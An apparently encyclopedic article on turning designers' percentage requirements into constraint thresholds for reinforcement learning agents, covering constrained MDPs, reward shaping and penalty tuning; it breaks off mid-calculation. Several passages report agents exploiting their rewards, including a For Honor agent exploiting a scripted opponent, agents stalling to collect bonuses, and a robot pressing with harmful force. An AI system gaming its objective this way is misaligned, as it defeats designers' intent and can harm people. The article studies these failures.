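# Percentage-based behavioural requirements for reinforcement learning agents

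## Agents, rewards and requirements stated as percentages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers often think about how frequently an agent should behave in a certain way. For example, the designer of a video-game character that has to reach a goal tile in a small arena may also want it to look at a visible marker 90% of the time, avoid forbidden terrain (lava) 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. These are percentage requirements, which set a minimum or maximum for how often a given behaviour occurs, as a percentage of the time or of the attempts at the task.

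*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) uses this arena and these three requirements as its opening example. The work came from Ubisoft La Forge, a research group at the game company Ubisoft, and Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Quebec. The requirements interfere with the task to different degrees. The character can face the marker while walking towards the goal, because it controls its movement and turning separately. Lava, however, may block the shortest route, and the character has to take a separate action to recharge its energy. A learning algorithm cannot use the requirements as the designer words them, because it works on numbers that arrive step by step.

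### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Time in the arena runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its present situation, and picks an action. The agent receives 53 numbers, including its position and velocity, the direction and distance of the goal, its energy level, whether the marker is within its field of view, and 25 probes of the surrounding ground, each 1 for lava or 0 for safe ground. Its action consists of five numbers: two for velocity, one for turning, one to trigger a jump and one to trigger a recharge.

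The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then produces the next state. Chance may play a part, so the theory describes this step with a transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of landing in state $s_{t+1}$ after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. This notation assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the past matters, the state has to include information about it. Roy and colleagues include the rate at which each behaviour has occurred so far in the current attempt, along with the time remaining, so that an agent that has already spent many steps in lava can in principle act differently from one that has not.

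The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. Training changes the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose weights the algorithm adjusts. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In the arena, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out.

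The reward is a single number $R(s,a)$ that the agent receives at every step. In the arena it is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, plus a small amount that depends on whether the agent has just moved closer to the goal or further away. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Most algorithms weight this sum by a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 by which each later step counts for less than the one before. The quantity to maximise is then the expected discounted return,

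$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy $\pi$ might produce, each weighted by its probability.

Roy and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.9 in the arena. At the outset, the reward of 1 for a goal twenty steps away is worth $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and an agent that gets there sooner collects more. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is ten steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99.

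In this scheme, the designer never states which action is right in which state. Roy, whose doctoral thesis this is, sees that as the method's main attraction. The designer has to be able to rate solutions but need not know how to produce one, so the agent may find strategies that no expert had thought of. The same freedom makes the reward an indirect way to specify behaviour. The designer wants a behaviour, writes down a reward, and gets whatever behaviour collects the most of it, a path Roy describes as convoluted.

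The practice rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that the textbook authors Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto put forward. It holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Roy and colleagues argue that the hypothesis, even if true, does not guarantee that the reward for a given behaviour has a simple form, or one that a person could find by intuition. That seems a fair reply, because the hypothesis is about whether a suitable reward exists, while a designer working to a deadline also has to write it.

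### Constrained Markov decision processes

States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and an equal number of limits, or thresholds, $d_1, \dots, d_K$. A cost has the same form as a reward: it is a number that depends on the state and the action and arrives at every step. Costs add up over an episode as rewards do, with the same kind of discounting, so that each policy has an expected total $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ for each cost. The problem is to find

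$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A policy is feasible if its expected total for each cost is at or below the limit for that cost. The problem is to find a feasible policy with the highest expected reward. The arena has three requirements, so $K$ is 3. A policy that respects the limits on lava and energy but looks away from the marker too often is not feasible, however quickly it reaches the goal.

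A CMDP thus treats reward and costs separately, so extra reward cannot make up for exceeding a cost limit. Reducing a cost further once it is below the limit brings no benefit, so the optimal policy will enter lava as often as the limit allows whenever lava is a useful short cut. In such a case, a designer who asks for 99% should expect about 99% and has no reason to expect 100%.

The limits also apply to averages. $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is an expectation over episodes, so a single episode can go far beyond $d_k$ if others stay well below it.

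Adding constraints to a Markov decision process also raises the question of whether any policy can satisfy them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that this question is trivial for an ordinary Markov decision process, which has no constraints. With constraints, the answer can be no, because a designer may ask for a combination of percentages that no behaviour in that environment can deliver.

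The other change is that the best policy may have to randomise. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. Suppose instead that expected cost is limited to 0.25 and an agent must choose between two paths. The short path runs through lava and has a return of 10 and a cost of 1. The dry path has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. A deterministic agent can stay within the limit only by taking the dry path, for a return of 6. An agent that takes the short path with probability 0.25 and the dry path otherwise also stays within the limit, with an expected cost of exactly 0.25, and has a higher expected return of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

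*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, in a broad class of problems with countably many states, $M$ constraints and at least one feasible policy, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would. With three requirements, an optimal policy for such a problem might need to randomise in no more than three states. The arena has continuous positions, so the proof doesn't cover it, but the result gives a rough idea of how much randomising to expect.

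### From telephone networks to game characters

The theory is older than its use in machine learning. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) posed the problem in the form above, with one discounted reward to maximise under several inequality constraints, and later work cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for the framework. Communication networks were a central application. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where each kind of traffic tolerates different delays and losses. In some of these networks, a user could have a contract that guaranteed bounds on the probability of loss, on delay and on throughput for the whole session. A bound on the probability of loss is in effect a percentage requirement, and it is natural to write it as a constraint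 because the operator has promised a specific limit and does not want to trade lost data against throughput.

Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted the framework mostly for safety. An agent that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions, which is dangerous when it trains in the physical world. OpenAI, which released a set of simulated test environments called *Safety Gym* in 2019, gave the example of a factory robot arm that starts out by flailing at random while people work nearby. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, and called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable. They recommended that researchers measure the average cost over the whole of training as well as the cost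 of the finished policy, because collisions during training also matter.

Ray and colleagues also considered an objection to their proposal. Someone has to write the cost functions, and a mistake in a cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in a reward can, so constraints may only move the difficulty elsewhere. They answered that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that it is useful in itself to specify separately what the agent should and should not do. A cost for striking a person remains valid whatever the robot is building, whereas the reward for assembling one product gives little guidance for the next. The answer is reasonable, though at that stage they offered the benefit for learning and transfer as a conjecture. It also does not resolve the objection for costs written by hand, which include the arena's.

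Roy and colleagues wrote in their 2022 proposal that constrained reinforcement learning had "almost exclusively been used for safe RL". The remark applies to reinforcement learning but not to the older work on networks. Safety has remained a leading use since then. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) still describes maximising reward under safety constraints as a prevalent approach in safe RL. It adds that researchers write these constraints in many different ways, and that few have studied how the formulations relate to each other.

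Roy and colleagues wanted the framework to provide a convenient way to specify behaviour. A game character that stumbles into simulated lava during training harms nobody, and what matters is how it behaves once players meet it. Requirements on such a character tend to accumulate. In an article for Ubisoft Montréal's technology blog under the same title as the paper, Roy and Romoff (2022) showed an agent that had learned to find its way across a complex map but jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view from side to side. Another agent, which they had trained on the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to run away in order to ambush its opponent. The designers had not intended this tactic, which exploited a weakness in the opponent's scripted behaviour. Both agents were successfully maximising the reward they had been given, but it left out some of the requirements on their behaviour.

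The usual remedy is to repeat a cycle that Roy and colleagues divide into four steps. The designer characterises the desired behaviour, writes a reward function whose optimal policy should correspond to it, trains an agent, and inspects the result. If the character still jumps too much, the designer changes the reward and trains again, and each round requires a full training run. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy, so a bad result may mean that the reward is wrong or that the algorithm failed to optimise a correct one, and inspection does not show which. In practice the designer ends up looking for any reward that makes a particular algorithm produce acceptable behaviour. Roy and colleagues observe that most published research is about the training step and takes the reward as given.

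Roy and Romoff's proposal changes what the designer writes down in the second step. The designer still supplies a reward for the main task, but each further requirement is given as a percentage and a test that detects the behaviour. Their example allows jumping 10% of the time, so the character can still jump when it must. The proposal assumes that a program can recognise the behaviour, which is a modest assumption for lava in a simulated arena but would be a large one for a requirement such as "move naturally".

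A designer's "99%" cannot be given directly to the learning algorithm, because a CMDP requires a limit $d_k$ on a discounted total of costs, and a percentage is not on that scale. Roy and colleagues address this mismatch with indicator costs, which are 1 at a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The phrase "99% of the time" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the share of all steps that the agent spends outside lava or to the share of episodes in which it never touches lava.

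The usual way to discourage an agent from entering lava is to penalise it in the reward, which needs no constraints. OpenAI illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With an ordinary reward, the designer fixes the fine before training and finds out afterwards how often the car crashes. If the designer sets a constraint on the collision rate instead, training raises or lowers the fine, known in this role as a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate. The car learns from a fine in both cases, so if some particular fine led to exactly the right rate, the designer could write it into the reward at the start and would not need the constraint. However, the designer would have to know the amount before training, and a requirement such as "99% of the time" does not specify it.

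## How designers encode requirements as reward penalties

Practitioners use the term "reward shaping" to mean either subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the agent breaks a requirement or adding reward to guide the agent towards a goal it would otherwise rarely find. The arena's reward can contain both. The small bonus for moving closer to the goal should speed up learning, ideally without affecting what the fully trained agent does. A designer adds a penalty for lava, by contrast, to change what the trained agent does.

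### Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal and so seldom receives any signal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policies are optimal. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. In the arena, a natural choice is minus the distance to the goal, which rises as the agent approaches. For each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent then receives the extra reward

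$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with the same discount, once added and once subtracted, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The policy does not control that state, so the extra reward adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change which policies are best.

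Suppose the agent starts three tiles from the goal and the discount factor is 0.9. If it walks straight there, its shaping rewards are 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and their discounted sum is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. If it first steps back to go round some lava, its shaping rewards are −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and their discounted sum is also 3. The detour reduces the discounted goal reward because the agent arrives later, but it doesn't change the discounted total of the shaping rewards.

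Potential-based shaping cannot impose a percentage requirement because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A designer might try to discourage lava by giving lava tiles a potential of −1 and dry tiles a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping into lava then adds a penalty of 0.9. Stepping out on the next move adds a reward of 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting and so cancels the penalty. If the optimal policy spent 15% of its steps in lava before the designer added this term, it still does so afterwards.

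Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any reward that does not come from a potential may make an originally suboptimal policy optimal. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. Other changes can still be harmless in a particular environment, such as a lava penalty too small to make any detour worthwhile. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

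The guarantee depends on the exact form of the shaping term, including the factor $\gamma$. Roy and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem for the arena's shaping reward, but say only that the reward depends on whether the agent moved closer to the goal or further away. If it is the plain change in distance, with no $\gamma$, the sum no longer cancels completely, which leaves a penalty at every step of 0.1 times the distance to the goal, multiplied by the shaping's scale. This probably matters little in the arena, where the shaping is small, but it would slightly favour a quick route through lava over a slower one that avoids it.

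### What a penalty weight has to get right

The penalised reward for the arena's three requirements is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - w_{\text{not-looking}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not-looking}} - w_{\text{in-lava}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{in-lava}} - w_{\text{no-energy}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{no-energy}}.$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, including the shaping term, and each $\mathbf{1}$ is the indicator cost of the behaviour in its subscript. Each penalty weight $w$ is the fixed amount the agent loses every time it shows that behaviour. The designer's three percentages don't appear in the formula, so the designer has to find three weights that produce them.

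A penalty weight sets how much reward the agent loses for each step in lava. Designers rarely have an opinion about that amount, and the right value depends on details of the task. Suppose a route through lava reaches the goal in 20 steps and the dry route takes 25. With a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, arriving five steps earlier adds about 0.05 to the discounted return. If the short route crosses lava on three consecutive steps halfway along, the break-even weight is about 0.053. The optimal agent crosses the lava if the weight is lower and walks round it if the weight is higher. If the lava lies at the very start of the route, the break-even weight falls to 0.018, because early penalties are discounted less. If it lies just before the goal, the break-even weight rises to 0.11. The break-even weight therefore varies by a factor of six, even though the designer wants the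 same thing in all three cases.

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on every other quantity in the reward. If the designer makes the goal worth 10 instead of 1, the weights must be ten times larger to have the same effect. Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the break-even weight for the lava halfway along from 0.053 to 0.015, even though the arena and the requirement stay the same.

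Weights also interact. A larger penalty for lava leads the agent to take longer routes, where it is more likely to run low on energy and has more steps in which it might look away from the marker. The energy weight that used to give the right percentage may then be wrong. According to Roy and colleagues, the agent ignores the requirements if the weights are too low and neglects the task if they are too high.

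For one kind of requirement, designers can use theory to decide how large a penalty to set. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, studied tasks in which an agent must reach a target without ever entering a forbidden state, which would end the episode. They proved that, in a system without noise, the optimal policy for the reward also solves the constrained problem if three conditions hold. The penalty must exceed the reward for reaching the target, there must be no extra reward for approaching it, and the weight on running costs such as fuel must be small enough that an episode's total costs cannot outweigh the target reward. To find that weight, they first solve two simpler versions of the problem.

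Their result depends on the requirement being "never". Any penalty above the bound gives the same optimal behaviour, so in theory a designer can overestimate the penalty, although they warn that very large penalties make training unstable. Overestimating is not safe for a 99% requirement, because a weight that is too high may produce an agent that avoids lava entirely and takes long detours that the designer did not require. Whether some fixed weight would give exactly 99% and how a designer could find it are separate questions.

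### Bonuses, penalties and the length of an episode

A designer could also reward the agent for looking at the marker instead of penalising it for looking away. A bonus of $b$ for looking equals a constant reward of $b$ at every step minus a penalty of $b$ for not looking. The constant reward would make no difference if all episodes had the same length, but in the arena the agent stops receiving it when it reaches the goal and ends the episode.

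Roy and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on imitation learning, warn that bonuses can lead an agent to delay the end of an episode. A small bonus is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving $b$ at every step indefinitely is worth $10b$, while reaching the goal gives a single reward of 1. If $b$ is more than about 0.1 and plenty of time remains, an agent next to the goal collects more reward by standing still and facing the marker than by finishing.

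Penalties have the reverse effect, because an agent that loses reward at every step gains by ending the episode quickly. In the arena this is mostly harmless, since the only way to finish early is to reach the goal. But the incentive to finish early can still conflict with another requirement, for instance if the agent cuts through lava to end a low-energy penalty sooner. In a game where a fatal fall also ended the episode, an agent far from its goal might get the most reward by jumping off the nearest ledge. The sign of a reward term therefore affects behaviour unrelated to the requirement it is meant to encode.

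### A search over 343 combinations of weights

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find suitable weights in the arena. They chose seven values for each weight, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent with each combination. This took 7 runs for the marker requirement alone, 49 for the marker and lava together, and 343 for all three requirements. They trained each agent for 3 million steps, then measured its behaviour over 1,000 episodes.

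With the marker alone, all seven weights produced an agent that looked at it at least 90% of the time, and the agents with weights from 0.1 to 2 also navigated well. When lava was added, only two of the 49 agents met both requirements and performed well, one with weights of 0.1 and 2 and the other with 0.25 and 1. With three requirements, none of the 343 agents both met them all and reached the goal reliably. Roy and colleagues conclude that reward engineering "clearly does not scale" as the control problem becomes more complex.

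The trend supports them, but the experiment has several weaknesses. The grid was coarse, with seven values spanning a factor of 100. Neighbouring values were on average more than a factor of two apart, so a narrow range of good weights could fall between them. One of the two successful pairs also included 0.1, the lowest value on the grid, which usually suggests that the search should extend lower. A per-step penalty of 0.1 is not small here, since a goal twenty steps away is worth only about 0.12 at the start. The complete failure with three requirements therefore shows only that no combination on this grid worked in these runs.

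Chance may also have affected the results. The counts imply one training run per combination, and deep reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated with the same settings. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, but neither 0.1 with 1 nor 0.25 with 2 succeeded. This suggests either chance or a very irregular pattern of good weights.

A competent designer would also not search a full grid. The number of runs multiplies by seven with each new requirement and would reach 16,807 for five, but that growth comes from the grid, not the penalties. One could start from the pairs that worked for two requirements and vary only the third weight, or use an algorithm that picks each new combination based on earlier results. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge and other search strategies can ease the burden, but they did not try any. Their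 stronger evidence is that the share of successful runs fell from most of the seven to 4% and then to none as requirements were added, because having fewer successful combinations makes any search harder.

The comparison with constrained learning is also uneven. Roy and colleagues trained constrained agents for 3 million steps with one requirement, but for 10 million with five. They report no constrained run in the arena with the same three requirements as the penalty search, so some of the 343 agents that failed may have needed more training. They also tuned the constrained method. With five requirements, it failed at the main task until they added another constraint on reaching the goal, and they chose how often to adjust the Lagrange multipliers after preliminary experiments.

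Even so, the 343 runs used just over a billion training steps without finding an acceptable agent, about a hundred times as many as one constrained run of 10 million steps. Longer training for each penalty run would have widened that gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that searching blindly for weights takes a lot of training, but weaker evidence that penalties cannot produce an acceptable agent. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, report a counterexample to the second claim. A well-chosen fixed penalty kept a simulated walking robot within its tilt limits almost throughout training, though they too had to search for the penalty.

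### How practitioners choose rewards

Designers usually write reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same among researchers who train self-driving cars. Researchers described their process for eight publications, and in every case they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the result was satisfactory. For walking robots, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite a reward with 16 terms and 11 distinct values, and note that adjusting a single setting may take four more training runs.

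Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with research or advanced course experience design a reward for a small simulated task. The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

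Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the two were close together and failed when they were far apart. One participant ranked the four situations by how desirable they seemed and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a step in the right direction. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants thought this way, judging how good each situation was in itself. But the algorithm maximises a sum over time, in which a modest reward collected at every step can exceed a large one that takes effort to reach. The same mistake produces the agent that stalls facing the marker beside the goal.

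Reward functions that worked in one training set-up often worked less well in another. Booth and colleagues took 5,196 reward functions for this task, trained agents with each, and ranked the functions by the agents' scores over the course of training. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward function did poorly at a discount factor of 0.99 and many times better at 0.8. This suggests that designers who tune penalties by hand may have to retune the weights if they later change the algorithm.

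These findings come from a single toy problem, and most of the participants were students. The scores depend on learning speed as well as final behaviour, which may account for part of the weak correlation. Still, choosing four numbers for a small grid should be easier than choosing penalties for a game character with several requirements.

A more recent study used a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's choice of the better landing in each pair, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Five saw the total reward that their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score for how well the resulting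 preferences agreed with the expert's.

Participants without the score adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and the agents later trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those with the score made about 44 adjustments and reached 63%. The groups were small, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Participants in both groups got immediate feedback on each adjustment, without training an agent. A designer who had to train an agent after each change could hardly go through fifty rounds.

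### Language models that write the reward

Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly automated this cycle with language models. The model reads a description of the task, and often the environment's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each one, scores the agents, and returns the results to the model, which revises the best candidate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates one round of Eureka, an early system of this kind, on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and the system trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded in 89% of its attempts, and the worst in none.

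The same work implements 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them on simulated robots with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed similarly. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because, the paper suggests, most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and the language model mainly tunes the coefficients after the first round. In those later rounds, the model is mostly adjusting weights as a designer would, but faster.

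Unwritten requirements remain a problem with automated methods too. Two members of the research team watched agents that these methods had trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. The panel was small and not wholly independent, but evidence from another task depends less on judgement. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the simulated arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

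Meeting percentage requirements would be easier to automate than producing natural movement. A designer could include the measured rates in each agent's score and use the language model to search for weights that meet the requirements. This search would replace the blind grid and use earlier results to choose which weights to try next. The benchmark's scores measure task success, not compliance with stated percentages, so they don't indicate how many attempts the search would take.

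## Turning a share of time into a constraint threshold

Roy and colleagues can turn a percentage into a limit $d$ because the discounted total of an indicator cost has a simple meaning.

### From an indicator cost to a probability

For lava, the indicator cost $C(s,a)$ is 1 in lava and 0 elsewhere, so its average at step $t$ is the probability that the agent is in lava at that step. The expected discounted total is therefore a weighted sum of probabilities:

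$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Pr(\text{in lava at step } t).$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ do not add up to 1, so this total is not yet a probability. They add up to

$$Z(\gamma, T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

when $\gamma$ is below 1, and to the number of steps, $T+1$, when there is no discounting. Dividing every weight by $Z$ produces the visitation distribution,

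$$x_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z(\gamma,T)} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

To draw from this distribution, one would run an episode, pick one of its steps at random with probability proportional to $\gamma^t$, and note the state and action at that step. The chance of finding the agent in lava is then its discounted share of time in lava, and

$$J_C(\pi) = Z(\gamma,T) \cdot \Pr(\text{in lava}), \qquad (s,a) \sim x_\pi.$$

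Dividing both sides of the constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ by $Z$ leaves a probability on the left and a normalised threshold $\tilde{d} = d/Z$ on the right. This threshold lies between 0 and 1, and the designer can set it directly, for example to 0.01.

In a four-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9, the steps have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which add up to 3.439. If the agent is in lava on the third step only, its discounted share of time in lava is 0.81/3.439, or about 24%. Its plain share, which counts all steps equally, is 25%.

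A designer whose software expects the unnormalised limit $d$ has to multiply the percentage by $Z$. For a 1% limit on lava, this gives:

| Discount factor | Steps in the episode | $Z$ | Limit $d$ on the discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | unlimited | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | unlimited | 100 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 86.6 | 0.87 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 200 | 200 | 2 |

Only the limit in the last row has an obvious meaning, which is two lava steps per episode. The same percentage gives limits that differ by a factor of twenty, so a designer who copied a limit from another project without checking the discount factor could end up with one that is badly wrong.

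*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) contains nearly the same conversion. It multiplies a permitted frequency of dangerous actions by $(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$ for an episode of $N$ steps, which gives a limit of 10 for a frequency of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99. It also states the assumption that costs are spread uniformly over the episode. The algebra above does not need this assumption because it concerns the discounted share, but interpreting the threshold as an undiscounted share of time requires it or something close to it.

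### Requirements that say "at least"

A CMDP puts upper limits on costs, while the marker requirement is a lower limit, "look at the marker at least 90% of the time". The designer can invert the indicator. If $I$ is 1 when the agent is looking at the marker, then $1 - I$ is 1 when it is not, and the two probabilities add up to 1:

$$\Pr(\text{looking}) \ge 0.90 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \Pr(\text{not looking}) \le 0.10.$$

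Roy and colleagues value this because the constraint is always a cost, so the designer never has to use a bonus that might lead the agent to stall.

In the arena the complete list of requirements is longer than the three in the opening example. These are the thresholds that Roy and colleagues used:

| What the indicator detects | Threshold | Requirement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | at most 0.10 | Look at the marker at least 90% of the time |
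| Off the ground | at most 0.40 | Stay on the ground at least 60% of the time |
| In lava | at most 0.01 | Avoid lava at least 99% of the time |
| Above the speed limit | at most 0.01 | Keep to the speed limit at least 99% of the time |
| Below the minimum energy level | at most 0.01 | Keep enough energy at least 99% of the time |
| Goal reached | at least 0.99 | Reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes |

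The goal threshold, unlike the others, applies to episodes rather than steps. An agent reaches the goal on at most one step per episode, so the share of steps on which it does so could never come near 0.99. But the published pseudocode averages every indicator over steps, so the actual program presumably records success differently.

Some of these indicators have a second number built into their definitions. On the project's web page, Roy, Girgis and colleagues give the speed limit as 75% of the character's maximum speed. A designer who found the character too hasty could lower either the 75% or the 1%, with different effects. The marker requirement likewise depends on the width of the character's field of view.

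The wording of a requirement can also differ from what its indicator measures. The web page describes the second requirement as jumping no more than 40% of the time, but the indicator detects whether the character is off the ground. If one jump kept the character in the air for five steps, an agent that triggered a jump on every tenth step would be jumping on 10% of steps but off the ground for 50% of them. The difference grows in OpenWorld, a much larger map where Roy and colleagues also tested the method, because it has pads that throw the character into the air without a jump action.

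### Limits on other kinds of cost

Without indicators and normalisation, a designer may not know what limit to set. Roy and colleagues point to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), in which Zhang, Vuong and Ross trained six simulated robots to walk under a speed limit. The cost at each step was the robot's speed. To set each limit, they first trained an agent without constraints on a million samples, then took half of its discounted cost. The limits included 103.12 for a four-legged robot called Ant, 151.99 for HalfCheetah and 20.14 for Humanoid. Such numbers would be very hard to guess, and each new robot requires another preliminary training run.

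Normalising would have made even these limits easier to read. With their discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, $Z$ is almost exactly 100 for an episode that runs to the end, so a limit of 103.12 means a discounted average speed of about 1.03 in the simulator's units. A designer would still need to know whether 1.03 is fast for that robot, but could look that up. A limit on average speed also differs from the arena's requirement, because a robot can sprint for half the time and stand still for the other half without exceeding the limit.

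In a second set of tasks, two of the robots earned reward for running round a circle but were supposed to stay inside a narrower strip. The cost was an indicator, equal to 1 whenever the robot was outside the strip, and the limit was 50. The discount factor was 0.995, which makes $Z$ about 199 over 1,000 steps, so a discounted total of 50 lets the robot spend about a quarter of its discounted time outside the strip. Without discounting, the same limit would allow 5% of the steps. The algorithm's pseudocode discounts the costs, but a reader who saw only the limit could easily assume the stricter meaning. Even with an indicator cost, the limit has to be divided by $Z$ before it can be read as a percentage.

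Count-style limits remain common. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for strict safety requirements, gives 25 as a typical value in the *Safety Gymnasium* benchmark. In an episode of 1,000 steps with an indicator cost and no discounting, that would be 2.5% of the time. The paper sets the limit to zero instead, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. A limit of zero avoids the problem of translation. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that the behaviour has probability zero at every step, whatever the discount factor or episode length. The difficulties in the rest of this section arise only if the designer is willing to tolerate some of the behaviour.

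*Recovery RL* (2020) restricted costs to indicators before Roy and colleagues did, and also used a threshold between 0 and 1, but it ended each episode at the first violation. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability that an episode contains a violation, so the same kind of cost and threshold limits the share of episodes with a violation instead of the share of steps.

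Roy and colleagues claim that their restriction allows specification with little or no tuning, which they call "zero-shot", provided that training finds a feasible policy and the constraint is binding. A constraint is binding if the agent would exceed the limit without it. This condition can fail when, for example, an agent has no use for jumping and so stays on the ground far more than 60% of the time. The claim is justified for the threshold itself, because the designer can work out what 0.01 permits before training. It does not settle whether the designer wanted the discounted share, the plain share or some third quantity.

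### Discounted share and plain share

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the agent stays on dry ground for the first 50, then walks into lava and remains there. It spends 150 of the 200 steps in lava, a plain share of 75%. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted share is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=50}^{199} 0.9^t}{\sum_{t=0}^{199} 0.9^t} \approx 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005,$$

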